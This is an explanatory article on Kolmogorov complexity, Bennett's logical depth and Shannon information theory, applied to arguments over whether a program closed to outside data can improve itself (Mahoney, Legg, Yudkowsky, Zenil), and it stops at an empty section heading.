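# Logical depth and time-bounded complexity: what computation adds, and whether it lifts the information limits on self-improvement

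## Why running a program seems to add no information

Logical depth and time-bounded complexity measure the computing work behind a piece of data. They belong to algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science that measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it. The field's basic measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string and then halts, however long that program runs. By this measure, a computation adds almost no information to what its program and input already contain. The same result follows, by a different argument, from Claude Shannon's older information theory of 1948.

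Some people have concluded from this result that a program cut off from outside data cannot improve itself. Others reply that Kolmogorov complexity leaves out something real. Logical depth (roughly, the least time in which a plausible short program can produce a string) is one of several attempts to account for it, all of which reuse the tools of Kolmogorov complexity.

Three people developed that machinery independently. *Kolmogorov Complexity and its Applications* (Li and Vitányi, 1990) traces it to a 1960 technical report by Ray Solomonoff, a 1965 paper by Andrei Kolmogorov, and a 1969 paper by Gregory Chaitin.

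### Programs as strings of bits

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate every other one: given a description of another machine together with that machine's input, it produces the same output. An ordinary programming language on a computer with unlimited memory would do as well. Everything the machine reads is bits, so a program is itself a string of zeros and ones, and it has a length. Fix one universal machine U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then

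K(x) = the length of the shortest program p such that U(p) = x.

Programs here must be self-delimiting, meaning U can determine from the bits where a program ends. Without this condition, two programs written one after the other could be ambiguous, since 0000 could be 00 followed by 00, or 0 followed by 000. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe how to meet the condition with few extra bits by writing the string's length in front of it, in a code that marks its own end. A string of n bits then takes about n + 2 log n + 1 bits (logarithms are to base 2 throughout). Some treatments drop the condition, but the two versions of K differ by at most a term of the order of log n, and the choice between them doesn't affect anything below.

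K(x) depends on the choice of U, or of programming language, but only up to a constant. A Java compiler can be written in LISP, so the shortest LISP program for x exceeds the shortest Java program for x by at most the length of that compiler, plus a little packaging. The compiler is the same for every x. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares this to a self-extracting archive, where a sender who doubts that a friend has the right decompression program attaches it to the file. The general result is the invariance theorem, and it is why nearly every statement about K carries an unspecified constant c. The constant hardly matters for a long string, but it can outweigh everything else for a string of forty bits, so a claim about the exact complexity of a short string means very little.

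K(x|y), the conditional complexity of x given y, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. It is roughly how much you would have to send a friend who already has y so that they could reconstruct x. If the two strings are nearly alike, a short list of corrections is enough, so K(x|y) is small. If they are unrelated, K(x|y) is about as large as K(x). K(x|x) is bounded by a constant, because the program only has to copy its input.

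### The digits of π and a million coin tosses

A routine of fixed size can print the first n binary digits of π for any given n. A self-delimiting specification of n takes about log n + 2 log log n bits, or about 29 bits for n = 1,000,000. So K of the million-digit string is at most about 29 bits plus the length of the routine, which fits into a few lines of code. This short description is not apparent from the digits. Li and Vitányi note that statistical surveys of the decimal digits of π have found no significant departure from randomness.

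A program can print the record of a million fair coin tosses by quoting it in full, so K for this string is at most a million bits plus some overhead. A much shorter program almost certainly doesn't exist, as a count shows. There are 2^n strings of length n. The number of programs shorter than n − m bits is at most 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n−m−1), which is 2^(n−m) − 1, and each program outputs at most one string. The share of n-bit strings with K(x) below n − m is therefore less than 2^(−m). Fewer than one string in 128 has a program more than 7 bits shorter than itself, and fewer than one in 10^30 has a program more than 100 bits shorter. Almost every string is therefore incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

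No general method can pick them out, though, because K is uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute K(x) for every x. A second program could then use it as a subroutine to go through all strings in order and print the first x with K(x) > m. Apart from the number m, this second program has a fixed size, and encoding m takes only about log m + 2 log log m bits. For large enough m, the second program is therefore far shorter than m bits, yet it prints a string that has no program of m bits or fewer. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute K. Shen calls the argument a formal version of Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that a dozen English words cannot define" itself defines that number in no more than a dozen words.

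An algorithm can approximate K(x) from above by running every program up to a certain length for t steps, recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x, and repeating with a larger t. The estimate never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x). But some programs never halt, and no general method identifies them, so nobody can tell when the estimate has stopped falling.

Proof has the same limit. Chaitin showed that every formal theory whose theorems are all true has a bound L such that the theory proves no statement of the form "K(x) > L". Shen gives a rough figure of at most 100,000 bits for L under most natural choices. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), citing Chaitin, gives a bound that is often no more than a few thousand bits. A string of a million coin tosses almost surely has complexity above both figures, but ordinary mathematics cannot prove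 that it does.

### Why a computation cannot raise K by much

Let f be a computable function, and let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes it. For every x on which f gives an output,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c depends on neither x nor f.

The proof constructs a program for f(x) from p, the shortest program for x, and q, the shortest program for f. The new program consists of a fixed routine followed by q and then p. The routine reads q and p, runs p to obtain x, applies q to x and prints the result. Because both programs are self-delimiting, the routine can detect where q ends and p begins. The new program has length K(f) + K(x) + c, where c is the length of the routine, so the shortest program for f(x) can be no longer than this.

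In the π example, x is the number n and f is the digit routine. The output is a million bits long, but K(f(x)) is hardly larger than K(x). When K(f(x)) is much larger than K(x), the inequality implies that f is a long program that already contained the extra bits. A function can also lower K, for instance by erasing its input and printing a zero.

Repetition does not get around the limit. Suppose a program applies f to its own output a billion times. The combined operation can be described by giving f and the number of rounds, which tells the program when to stop. Specifying a billion takes about 40 bits, so the final string can contain at most about 40 bits more than the bound for a single round, up to a constant.

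*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists the inequality among the standard properties of K and explains it as meaning that transforming x does not increase its information content. Shen takes a version of it, called conservation of information, as one of three axioms. The other two are that a program can approximate the measure from above, and that the number of strings with complexity below n is 2^n up to a constant factor. Any function that satisfies all three equals Kolmogorov complexity up to an additive constant. Anyone who thinks computation creates information therefore needs a different quantity, not an adjusted version of K, because non-increase is one of the properties that determine K.

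The inequality covers only deterministic functions. Even a very short program that flips coins can, with overwhelming probability, print an incompressible string. The coin supplies those bits, but they almost never add much information about any fixed string y. Grünwald and Vitányi give the relevant theorem, which goes back to Leonid Levin. The information that x carries about y is the number of bits by which the shortest program for y shrinks once the shortest program for x is available. Deterministic processing of x can raise this amount by at most the length of the processing program, plus a constant. Randomised processing can raise it by d further bits only with a probability that shrinks like 2^(−d).

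### Shannon's counterparts

Shannon's theory deals with random sources, where Kolmogorov's deals with single strings. If a random variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x),

and this is, to within one bit, the average number of bits that the best code needs to transmit an outcome. A fair die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits.

For any function f, H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). The entropy of the pair (X, f(X)) equals H(X) plus the uncertainty about f(X) that remains once X is known, which is zero. It also equals H(f(X)) plus the uncertainty about X that remains once f(X) is known, which is never negative. Hence H(X) is at least H(f(X)). Reporting only whether the die came up odd or even reduces the entropy from 2.58 bits to 1, while relabeling the six faces leaves it at 2.58. The inequality rules out any deterministic process whose output is less predictable,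 on average, than its input.

The data processing inequality concerns information about something else. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. For any function T,

I(X;T(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y).

Averaging, smoothing or plotting thermometer readings may make them easier to use, but it doesn't give them more information about the room's temperature than they had when they came off the instrument. The same is true of randomised processing. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) describes a chain in which Z affects X and X affects Y, so any information Y has about Z came through X. Here Z is the temperature, X the readings and Y the processed readings. The data processing inequality therefore rules out learning more about the world from data by working on the data alone.

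The two theories agree closely on average. For a source with a computable probability distribution P, the expected value of K(x) is at least the entropy and exceeds it by at most K(P) plus a constant, a result that *Information vs Dimension* (2024) credits to Cover, Gács and Gray. The K(P) term can be large. If a source always emits the same string of a million incompressible bits, its entropy is zero because the outcome is certain, but K(P) is about a million bits because anyone who can describe the source can recover the string. Similarly, if a program receives no data or random bits after it starts, its output is certain from the beginning and has zero Shannon entropy, whatever the program computes along the way.

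### Time does not enter

None of these quantities depends on running time. Shen's definition of complexity explicitly sets no limit on how long decompression may take. In the proof above, the combined program runs p and then q, and its length is the same however long that takes. Entropy and mutual information depend only on probabilities, so two procedures that turn the same inputs into the same outputs have the same effect on both, even if one is a trillion times slower.

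Finzi and colleagues treat the result as the first of three apparent paradoxes in information theory. They point out that mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information, and that engineers use deterministic generators to produce numbers that serve as random. They trace the conflict in part to an assumption both theories share, that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. For such an observer, a program and its output are interchangeable. Li and Vitányi had already distinguished, in 1990, strings that take a lot of effort to compress from equally compressible strings that take none, though K assigns both the same value.

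Suppose one person has the short program for π and another has a printout of the first million digits. Given the program and the number of digits, n, the conditional complexity of the printout is a constant, so by every measure above the first person already has all the information that the second has. But if both are asked for the 900,000th digit, the second can look it up, while the first has to compute it. The printout therefore gives the second person an advantage that these measures don't capture.

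## The argument that a closed program cannot improve itself

When a program writes another program, the inequality K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c bounds the successor's complexity. Some people infer that a closed program, meaning one that receives no data or random bits from outside after it starts, can improve itself only up to a limit, called the information ceiling. The inference also depends on a premise that ties ability to complexity. The bound is a theorem, and the disagreement is almost entirely about the premise.

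### The bound for n rewrites

Suppose a closed program P_0 prints a new program P_1 and hands over to it, P_1 does the same with P_2, and so on. As with any repeated function, the starting point and the number of rounds are enough to reconstruct the result, so

K(P_n) ≤ K(P_0) + K(n) + c.

For n = 1,000, writing n takes about 10 bits and marking where it ends takes about 7 more, so the thousandth generation can exceed the first by about 17 bits plus overhead. Doubling the number of generations adds roughly one bit. If the program has a built-in rule for when to stop, such as a score to reach on a test, the description can leave out n. P_n includes everything the program has stored, so filling a disk with results doesn't get around the bound.

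In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, about as many as have ever lived on Earth by one estimate, and prints the highest-scoring one. That organism may look far more intricate than its ancestors, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's.

The log n term is small but necessary. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a post to SL4, a mailing list about the future of AI, Mahoney (2008) listed among the arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI) that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Another member, Peter de Blanc, answered with a counterexample, which McCabe (2008) quotes in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*. De Blanc's machine copies itself but adds 1 to a model number stored in its memory. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines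 are no more complex than the first, so one of them must eventually print a successor that is more complex. The extra complexity comes from the model number, which doesn't make the machine better at anything.

### Legg's theorem on predictors

The argument gets from a limit on complexity to a limit on ability only by assuming that a more able program must be more complex. People often treat this assumption as obvious. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, asks whether a system can invent "a more capable and so a more complex system", as if greater complexity followed from greater capability.

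The conclusion follows for one kind of ability. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers endless sequences of bits, each generated by a program. A predictor reads the sequence so far and guesses the next bit, and it has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n minus a constant, even if it has unlimited time and data.

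For any predictor p, the proof builds a sequence that p always gets wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the bits before it. The program that generates the sequence consists of p plus a short routine that flips its predictions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity greater than n, so p's own complexity must be at least about n.

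Together with the bound on rewrites, this proves the strongest version of the information ceiling. Suppose K(P_0) is 8 million bits, or one megabyte. Then no descendant of P_0 within 1,000 generations can learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to n if n exceeds 8 million by more than about 17 bits plus a constant.

The limit is much less restrictive than it sounds, because the extra bits have to contain a particular fact about which programs print forever. Legg also constructs a predictor that nearly matches the lower bound, with a complexity of n plus a term of the order of log n. It stores one number, h, the count of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. At each step it runs all programs of that size in parallel until h of them have printed enough symbols, then copies the prediction of one that fits the sequence so far. Writing down h takes about n bits, which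 accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity, and n bits of anything else would be useless to it.

Far less is enough for sequences that are not absurdly slow to compute. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce, for all n beyond some point. A sequence can escape it only by needing at least 2^n steps again and again, and at n = 300 that is more than 10^90 steps. Legg calls such sequences "practically impossible to compute". A closed program can contain this predictor from the start, so the sequences that the ceiling puts out of its reach are ones that no physical machine could go on producing. (The predictor is itself hopelessly slow, which is a separate problem.)

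The complexity of a single sequence is also a poor measure of how hard the sequence is to predict. A million random bits followed by zeros forever is a very complex sequence, but a predictor that always guesses zero learns it, in the sense that it makes no errors after the first million bits.

### The halting problem and a bucket of random bits

Yudkowsky's post is a reply to a similar argument that measures ability by the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. If a solver gives the right answer for every program up to some size, that size can exceed the solver's own complexity by at most a constant. This is because, much as in Legg's proof, a program slightly larger than the solver can run the solver on its own code and then do the opposite of the answer. The argument's conclusion is that a system can solve the problem for larger and larger programs only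 by taking in complexity from outside.

Yudkowsky points out that although a program that solves the halting problem for all programs of size N must have a complexity of about N or more, it doesn't follow that adding complexity makes a program a better solver. As he puts it, "Swallowing a bucket of random bits will increase your Kolmogorov complexity too." The bound is also very loose. He would be astonished by a Turing machine with 500 states that solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states.

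This objection doesn't depend on running time, and it applies wherever someone treats Kolmogorov complexity (K) as a score. McCabe points out that a billion personal computers have a K not much greater than that of one, because "a billion of these" is a short description, but together they can do far more work.

Outside data would not remove the halting limit. Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes the correct answers to the halting problem. A system could benefit only if its builders had made it trust the light, since it couldn't check the answers without already being able to solve the problem. And in a universe that follows computable laws, no such light exists. A closed system with enough memory can also work through every experience it might have and its own reactions to each, so seeing a proof written in the sky would give it nothing that it couldn't have found alone. In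 *Forbidden Information*, Levin reaches a related conclusion about mathematics in general, arguing that it is impossible to create significant information about a specific mathematical sequence. The halting limit therefore holds for open systems as much as for closed ones, and it gives no reason to think that shutting out the world stops a program from getting better at mathematics.

A closed program cannot learn new contingent facts about the world outside it. For example, it cannot work out how a coin landed in another room, and neither can any successor it writes, however clever. Yudkowsky grants a version of this, noting that looking at the real stars helps you find out where in the universe you are.

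### What Mahoney's model proves

In September 2008 Mahoney posted a draft paper with a formal model of recursive self-improvement and a program that satisfied it. Yampolskiy describes the model in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. A goal is a function G that assigns a score to any output. P(t) is what program P prints when given the number t as input and t steps to run, or 0 if it hasn't finished. P has goal G if, past some point, extra time never lowers the score and enough extra time always raises it. For Q to improve on P, both must have goal G and Q must score higher at some time limit, among other conditions. A program counts as recursively self-improving if it can print a successor that improves on it, which can do the same, and so on without end.

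Mahoney proves that the complexity of the nth program in such a series grows no faster than log n. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that the programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

But the theorem limits only complexity, and Mahoney's model allows the programs to keep improving forever. For example, let the goal be to print a large number, and let P_i print i times its time limit. Once both have time to finish, P_(i+1) always beats P_i, and P_i can write its successor just by adding 1 to i. Scores rise without limit, while complexity grows only by the bits needed to write i. Yampolskiy's reading holds only if K measures useful knowledge, but here the programs keep improving with almost no increase in K.

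The model isn't good evidence for self-improvement either, because its definition of improvement is so easy to meet. Mahoney called the accompanying program "rather trivial". In a message reproduced in Denis (2008), *Re: A model of RSI*, he conceded that under these definitions a program that rewrites itself is no different from a simple program that would score higher if it had more time to run. He wanted a definition that ruled out any information not available at the start, and asked the mailing list how to express that as a property of Turing machines.

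### Whether a program already has its successors' abilities

Mahoney's June 2008 list included a second argument, that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy turns it into a proof by contradiction. Suppose program R cannot solve a certain problem. If R rewrites itself and the new version solves the problem, then the rewriting was part of how R solved it, so R could solve it after all.

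The proof works only if R's abilities are defined to include everything its successors will ever do. That definition rules out self-improvement, but it also rules out learning, because it counts anything a student will eventually work out unaided as something the student can already do. Yudkowsky compares this to saying that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

In 2023 a Twitter user named atroyn gave a version that uses Kolmogorov complexity directly. Let intelligence be the ability to predict the world, and let p1 be a program of complexity k1, the least that its level of intelligence requires. A more intelligent program p2 would need a higher complexity, k2. But if p1 could write p2, p1 would itself be a description of p2, and k2 could not be higher than k1. Therefore p1 cannot write p2.

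*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the assumption that a better predictor is more complex. A predictor is a function from observations to predictions. An ideal one starts by giving simpler explanations higher probability, then updates on what it observes. A fairly short program can specify it, even with a scheme for approximating the parts that no program can compute exactly. A bad predictor can be vastly more complex, because a full description of it has to include every peculiar mistake it makes. So a successor may have a lower K than its predecessor and still predict better.

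The argument holds in one special case, when p1 is the shortest program that reaches its standard of prediction. If p1 could write a program that met a higher standard, a short routine could run p1 to obtain that program and then run it, so the higher standard would need at most k1 + c bits. Therefore p1 cannot write a program that meets a standard needing more than k1 + c bits.

Hardly any program starts in that position. Most software is full of unnecessary code, and Chaitin's theorem implies that nobody can prove a large program is the shortest one for its job. After n generations, an ordinary closed program can perform at most as well as the best program of complexity about K(P_0) + log n, and it may start far below that ceiling.

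To illustrate how high such a ceiling could be, Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe with simple laws, in which life evolves and a civilization spreads over many galaxies and does mathematics for trillions of years. By Kolmogorov's measure, the whole civilization contains 400 bits. A single human brain contains far more, because specifying one particular brain takes a long description, but nobody would expect that brain to be the better mathematician. Whether 400 bits would be enough is a guess, and no one could run the program. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit. He agrees that a mind without sensory input should not be able to find Busy Beaver(100), the largest number of steps that any 100-state Turing machine can run before halting. He doubts that any future civilization, with or without senses, could agree on the value for even a few dozen states.

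### Zenil's theorem on training without outside signal

The most recent formal version concerns large language models, programs that learn from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, builds the argument on Shannon's theory. Let D be the distribution of real data and Q_t the distribution that the model produces in round t. The next model trains on a mixture,

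α_t D + (1 − α_t) Q_t,

where α_t is the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. Training picks the new model Q_(t+1) that fits this mixture as closely as possible, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which underlies the usual way of training language models. Zenil argues that accounts of a machine improving itself with less and less human involvement imply that α_t shrinks to zero.

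If α_t is exactly zero, each model trains on a finite sample of its predecessor's output, and rare outputs drop out. A word that the model uses once in 10,000 draws has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If it is absent, a new model that fits the sample exactly will never use it, so it cannot come back in later rounds. Zenil proves that the expected entropy of the output falls each round until the model produces only a few kinds of output or a single one. (Zenil states that the loss per round is strictly positive, which can only be true until the model reaches that state.) By the data processing inequality, the model also cannot recover any information about D that it has lost.

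If α_t merely approaches zero, sampling errors become a second problem. They push the model's average in random directions, while fresh data pull it back towards the true average less and less as their share shrinks, so the model drifts away from D. This assumes that the errors stay about the same size. A system that drew larger and larger samples could shrink them, and if they shrank fast enough, the total drift would stay limited. According to Zenil, using several models doesn't help, since a group that trains on its own pooled output is still a closed loop.

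These results assume that each model only imitates the mixture, with no step that tests outputs and discards the bad ones. They apply to ability only if ability means resemblance to D, which is doubtful. A model that answers sums at random has higher entropy than one that always answers correctly. The framework also cannot represent a model that does better than its data. In the most favorable case Zenil considers, with a lasting share of real data and a model of unlimited capacity, Q_t converges to D.

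The exceptions matter even more for closed programs. Zenil counts anything whose correctness doesn't depend on the model's current output as outside signal, including simulator results and answers checked by an external verifier. A closed program can contain a simulator or a verifier from the start. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, had the rules of each game built in. Zenil accepts that the theorem does not cover systems with fixed rules and an independent test of success. A program can therefore be closed to the world without its α_t ever falling towards zero.

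Zenil replies that no perfect verifier exists for language, general reasoning or the physical world. A learned verifier can degrade in the same way, and the model will learn to exploit a crude fixed test. This worry is reasonable for open-ended tasks, and the experiments on self-training are relevant to it. But it is a claim about how good the available tests are, which the theorem does not establish.

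The last exception is Zenil's own proposal, program synthesis, in which the learner searches through possible programs, shortest first, for one that reproduces the data. From the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 it can infer "print the even numbers" and so produce 10 and 12, which were not in the sample. Strictly speaking, the data processing inequality still applies here, although Zenil says that the preference for short programs escapes it by bringing in information from outside. A fixed list of all programs is the same whatever the world is like, so it carries no information about the world, and a learner that uses it cannot end up with more information about the source than the data contained. The search can find a pattern that a cruder learner would miss, but a closed program could include the same search from the beginning, and what a learner gains by running the search is the result of computation.

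## Logical depth: measuring the work behind a string

In *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a way to measure the work behind a piece of data. He started from what makes a message valuable. A record of coin tosses has about as much information as a string of its length can have, by both Kolmogorov's and Shannon's measures, but nobody would pay for it. An ephemeris, a table of the daily positions of the moon and planets over a century, contains no more information than the equations of motion and starting positions used to calculate it, but people buy one to avoid repeating the calculation. Bennett concluded that a message's value lies in the work that its originator plausibly did and its receiver no longer has to do.

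Many other objects resemble the ephemeris. Vitányi (2019), in *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines*, gives the example of a book on number theory. Its theorems all follow from a few definitions, so its Kolmogorov complexity is very low, but rederiving the theorems would take a long time. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, uses a chess endgame table, which lists whether each position with only a few pieces left is a win, a draw or a loss. The rules of chess determine every entry, but filling in the table takes a lot of computation.

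Logical depth counts this work in computing steps. But the receiver has only the message, and a table of numbers could come from a long calculation or from someone who typed digits at random and happened to get the right ones. The definition therefore needs a standard for which origins are plausible, and Bennett worked through three simpler versions before reaching his.

### From the shortest program to the significance level

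Consider a hypothetical 1,000-bit string x. Its shortest program has 100 bits and runs for 2^40 steps, which takes about 18 minutes on a computer that does a billion steps a second. The only fast program for x contains all of x and prints it. This program has 1,010 bits, ten of them for the print instruction, and finishes in about 2^10 steps, or a microsecond.

The simplest measure of depth is the running time of the shortest program. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) adopts this measure for convenience but concedes that it isn't quite the correct definition. The measure gives x a depth of 2^40. If the slow program had 1,009 bits instead of 100, it would still be the shortest program by one bit, and the depth would still be 2^40. At 1,011 bits, the print program would be shorter, and the depth would drop to 2^10. The measure is unstable because a slight change to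 the string, or a switch to another programming language, could easily add or remove two bits.

Bennett therefore defined the depth of x as the least running time of any program for x that is at most s bits longer than the shortest. The depth is then 2^40 when s is below 910 and 2^10 otherwise. If the slow program had 1,009 bits, the depth would be 2^40 only at s = 0, which is appropriate because the evidence for a long computation would be weak. Sunehag builds on this version.

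The definition still ignores how many programs produce x. In Bennett's picture, a monkey types zeros and ones at random, so it types any given 100-bit program with probability 2^(−100) and any given 600-bit program with probability 2^(−600). Suppose the shortest program for x has 100 bits and takes 2^40 steps, while 2^500 different 600-bit programs each produce x in 2^10 steps. The monkey would type one of these faster programs with probability 2^(−100), so x would be as likely to come from a fast computation as from the slow one. But each fast program is 500 bits longer than the shortest, so the depth of x would still be 2^40 for every s below 500. Nobody knows whether real strings behave like this. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) lists as a major open problem whether a string with a high probability of coming from a fast program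 always has a short fast program.

Bennett's next version uses the monkey's odds directly. The algorithmic probability of x, written P(x), is the probability that a universal machine fed with random bits prints x and halts. A program p of length |p| contributes 2^(−|p|) to it, so

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that print x.

P_t(x) is the same sum restricted to programs that print x within t steps. In a later chapter, Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe*, x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

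P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b).

This works like a statistical test of the hypothesis that x came from a process of at most t steps. Bennett rejects the hypothesis when it is less likely than b tails in a row from a fair coin. For the invented string, P(x) is about 2^(−100), because the slow program dominates the sum. For any t between 2^10 and 2^40, P_t(x) is about 2^(−1010), because only the print program has finished. The ratio P_t(x)/P(x) is about 2^(−910), so x is deep with about 910 bits of confidence.

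The final definition returns to single programs, but compares each one with its own shortest description instead of with the shortest program for x. The logical depth of x at significance level s is

D_s(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − K(p) < s },

where T(p) is the number of steps that p runs on the universal machine U. In words, it is the least time in which x can come from a program that is itself compressible by fewer than s bits.

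A highly compressible program is an implausible origin for a string because it contains an unexplained coincidence. The print program for x quotes 1,000 bits that a 100-bit program could have generated, so its own complexity is only about 100 bits and it can be compressed by about 910. If x started out as a quoted string, then 1,000 bits with no cause behind them happened to match the output of a very short program. So few programs have 100 bits or less that coin tosses would match the output of one with a probability below 2^(−899). The significance level s is the most unexplained redundancy of this kind that a program may contain and still count as a plausible origin. The print program counts only when s is above about 910, so D_s(x) is 2^40 up to that level and about 2^10 beyond it.

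This definition also gives the right answer for the example with 2^500 long, fast programs. Suppose each program had a description m bits shorter than itself. If each description were preceded by a short fixed instruction to unpack it and run the result, the monkey would produce x by typing one of them with probability about 2^500 × 2^(m−600), or 2^(m−100). That cannot exceed P(x), which is about 2^(−99), so m is at most a few bits plus the length of the instruction. At least one of the fast programs is therefore almost incompressible, and D_s(x) drops to 2^10 at a small value of s.

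Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017), in *On the rate of decrease in logical depth*, use this reasoning to prove that the definitions by probability and by compressibility are nearly equivalent. Switching from one to the other changes the significance level by at most K(s) plus a constant. For s = 910, K(s) is less than 20 bits.

There is no single right value of s. Bennett sometimes omits it and assumes a conservative value, as a scientist might use a standard significance threshold. Depth can also fall gradually, rather than all at once as it does for x. Sunehag describes a search for an n-bit answer in which the searcher can recognize the answer but has no better method than trying candidates in order. If someone supplies the first k bits, the search takes up to 2^(n−k) tests. For a 40-bit answer, that is about a trillion tests without help and a billion with the first ten bits, so each extra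 bit of description halves the work. These counts apply to this procedure, and a cleverer method might need far fewer tests.

Depth also depends on what the receiver already has. Someone who already has the ephemeris saves no computation by receiving a second copy. Sunehag includes this in the definition by measuring description length on one fixed machine but counting steps on the system under study, with whatever that system has stored. The 1,000-bit string has depth 2^40 for a system that starts with nothing stored, but is shallow for one that kept the string from an earlier run.

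### Why zeros and coin tosses are both shallow

A very short program with a loop can print a million zeros about as fast as any program can print a million symbols. A program that quotes a million coin tosses and prints them is also fast. Unlike the print program for x, it is a plausible origin for its output, because the tosses are incompressible and so the program contains no redundancy that needs explaining. Both strings are shallow, though for their length the zeros have almost the lowest possible K and the tosses almost the highest.

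A string is shallow relative to its length. Writing n bits takes at least n steps, and Antunes and colleagues put the time to print a literal copy on their reference machine at on the order of n log n steps. A string is deep only if its plausible programs take much longer than that.

Time that a program wastes does not count toward depth. A program that idles for a year before it prints a row of zeros doesn't make the zeros deep, because another program prints them at once. Similarly, Bennett argues that an old rock isn't deep if a computer can quickly simulate its aging, even though its isotope ratios contain evidence of its age. He calls a fossil deep, however, because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution. This judgment is informal, since nobody can calculate the depth of a fossil.

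These examples come from Bennett's wider attempt to define the kind of complexity that increases when matter organizes itself. The abstract of his 1988 paper, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), contrasts a gas and a perfect crystal with the human body and the digits of π. He considered several other measures and found counterexamples to each. A vat of nitroglycerine has more free energy than a human body but is less complex. Bennett also wanted a quantity that cannot rise quickly, which rules out mutual information between distant parts of an object. That measure looks more promising than free energy because two cells from opposite ends of an animal share a whole genome, but smashing a piece of glass with a hammer also produces a great deal of mutual information in an instant, since the fragments have matching surfaces.

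The digits of π are a less certain example of depth than the abstract suggests. Bennett later used the second million digits as his example. The obvious program computes π, discards the first million digits and prints the next million. He knew of no short program that was also fast, but noted that nobody had proved the string deep. An ordinary computer can now compute these digits in about a second, so any depth the string has must be modest.

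Two shallow strings can be deep when put together. Let r be a record of 1,000 coin tosses, and let y be the string that has a 1 wherever x and r differ and a 0 wherever they agree. On its own, r is random, and so is y, because each bit of x has even odds of being flipped, so both are almost certainly shallow. But anyone who has both can recover x at once by comparing them. The pair has 2,000 bits, and a program of about 1,100 bits can produce it by quoting r and computing x in 2^40 steps. A program that prints the pair directly has about 2,010 bits, so that program is compressible by about 910 bits, the same as for x alone.

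### The halting probability and the halting table

Two objects can also contain the same information but differ in depth, as Chaitin's number Ω and the halting table do. Ω is the probability that a universal machine fed random bits ever halts, which equals the sum of P(x) over all strings x. The halting table lists every possible program, shortest first, with a 1 if it halts and a 0 if it doesn't.

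The first n bits of Ω are enough to work out the table for all programs of up to n bits. We can run all programs in parallel and, whenever a program p halts, add 2^(−|p|) to a running total. Once the total reaches the number given by the first n bits of Ω, no further program of n bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω. Thirty bits of Ω therefore determine about two billion entries. We can also work out Ω from the table. For any number r, some program runs this tally and halts if the total exceeds r. A table that covers programs slightly longer than n bits includes enough of these programs to determine the first n bits of Ω one at a time.

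The first n bits of Ω are nearly incompressible. If a much shorter program could produce them, it could be extended to find every halting program of up to n bits, collect their outputs, and print the first string not among them. That string would have a complexity above n but come from a program shorter than n bits, which is impossible. A print program is therefore a plausible origin for these bits, so Ω is as shallow as a record of coin tosses.

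The table, by contrast, has about 2^n entries but only about n bits of information, so a program that quotes it is far longer than necessary. A short program can produce it through the parallel run, which must continue until every program of n bits or fewer that ever halts has done so. The time this takes grows with n faster than any computable function. Bennett proved that the table has no other plausible origin that is quick. For any computable time limit and fixed significance level, a long enough initial segment of the table is deeper than the limit. Someone with the table can look up whether a program halts without doing any of the running that thirty bits of Ω would still require.

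A string is ambitious if running it as a program takes a long computation. Depth measures the work needed to plausibly produce the string, so an ambitious string can still be shallow. The 100-bit program for x is ambitious because it runs for 2^40 steps, but it is shallow because it is almost incompressible, so another program can plausibly and quickly print it.

A string whose origin is hard to find is cryptic, but it need not be deep. Depth measures how long it takes to produce the string from its best explanation, not how long it takes to find that explanation. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from random. The generator and seed together make a short, fast program for the output, so the output is shallow. If the generator is secure, the output is also cryptic, because nobody who has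 only the output can find that program in a reasonable time.

### How far depth depends on the machine and on s

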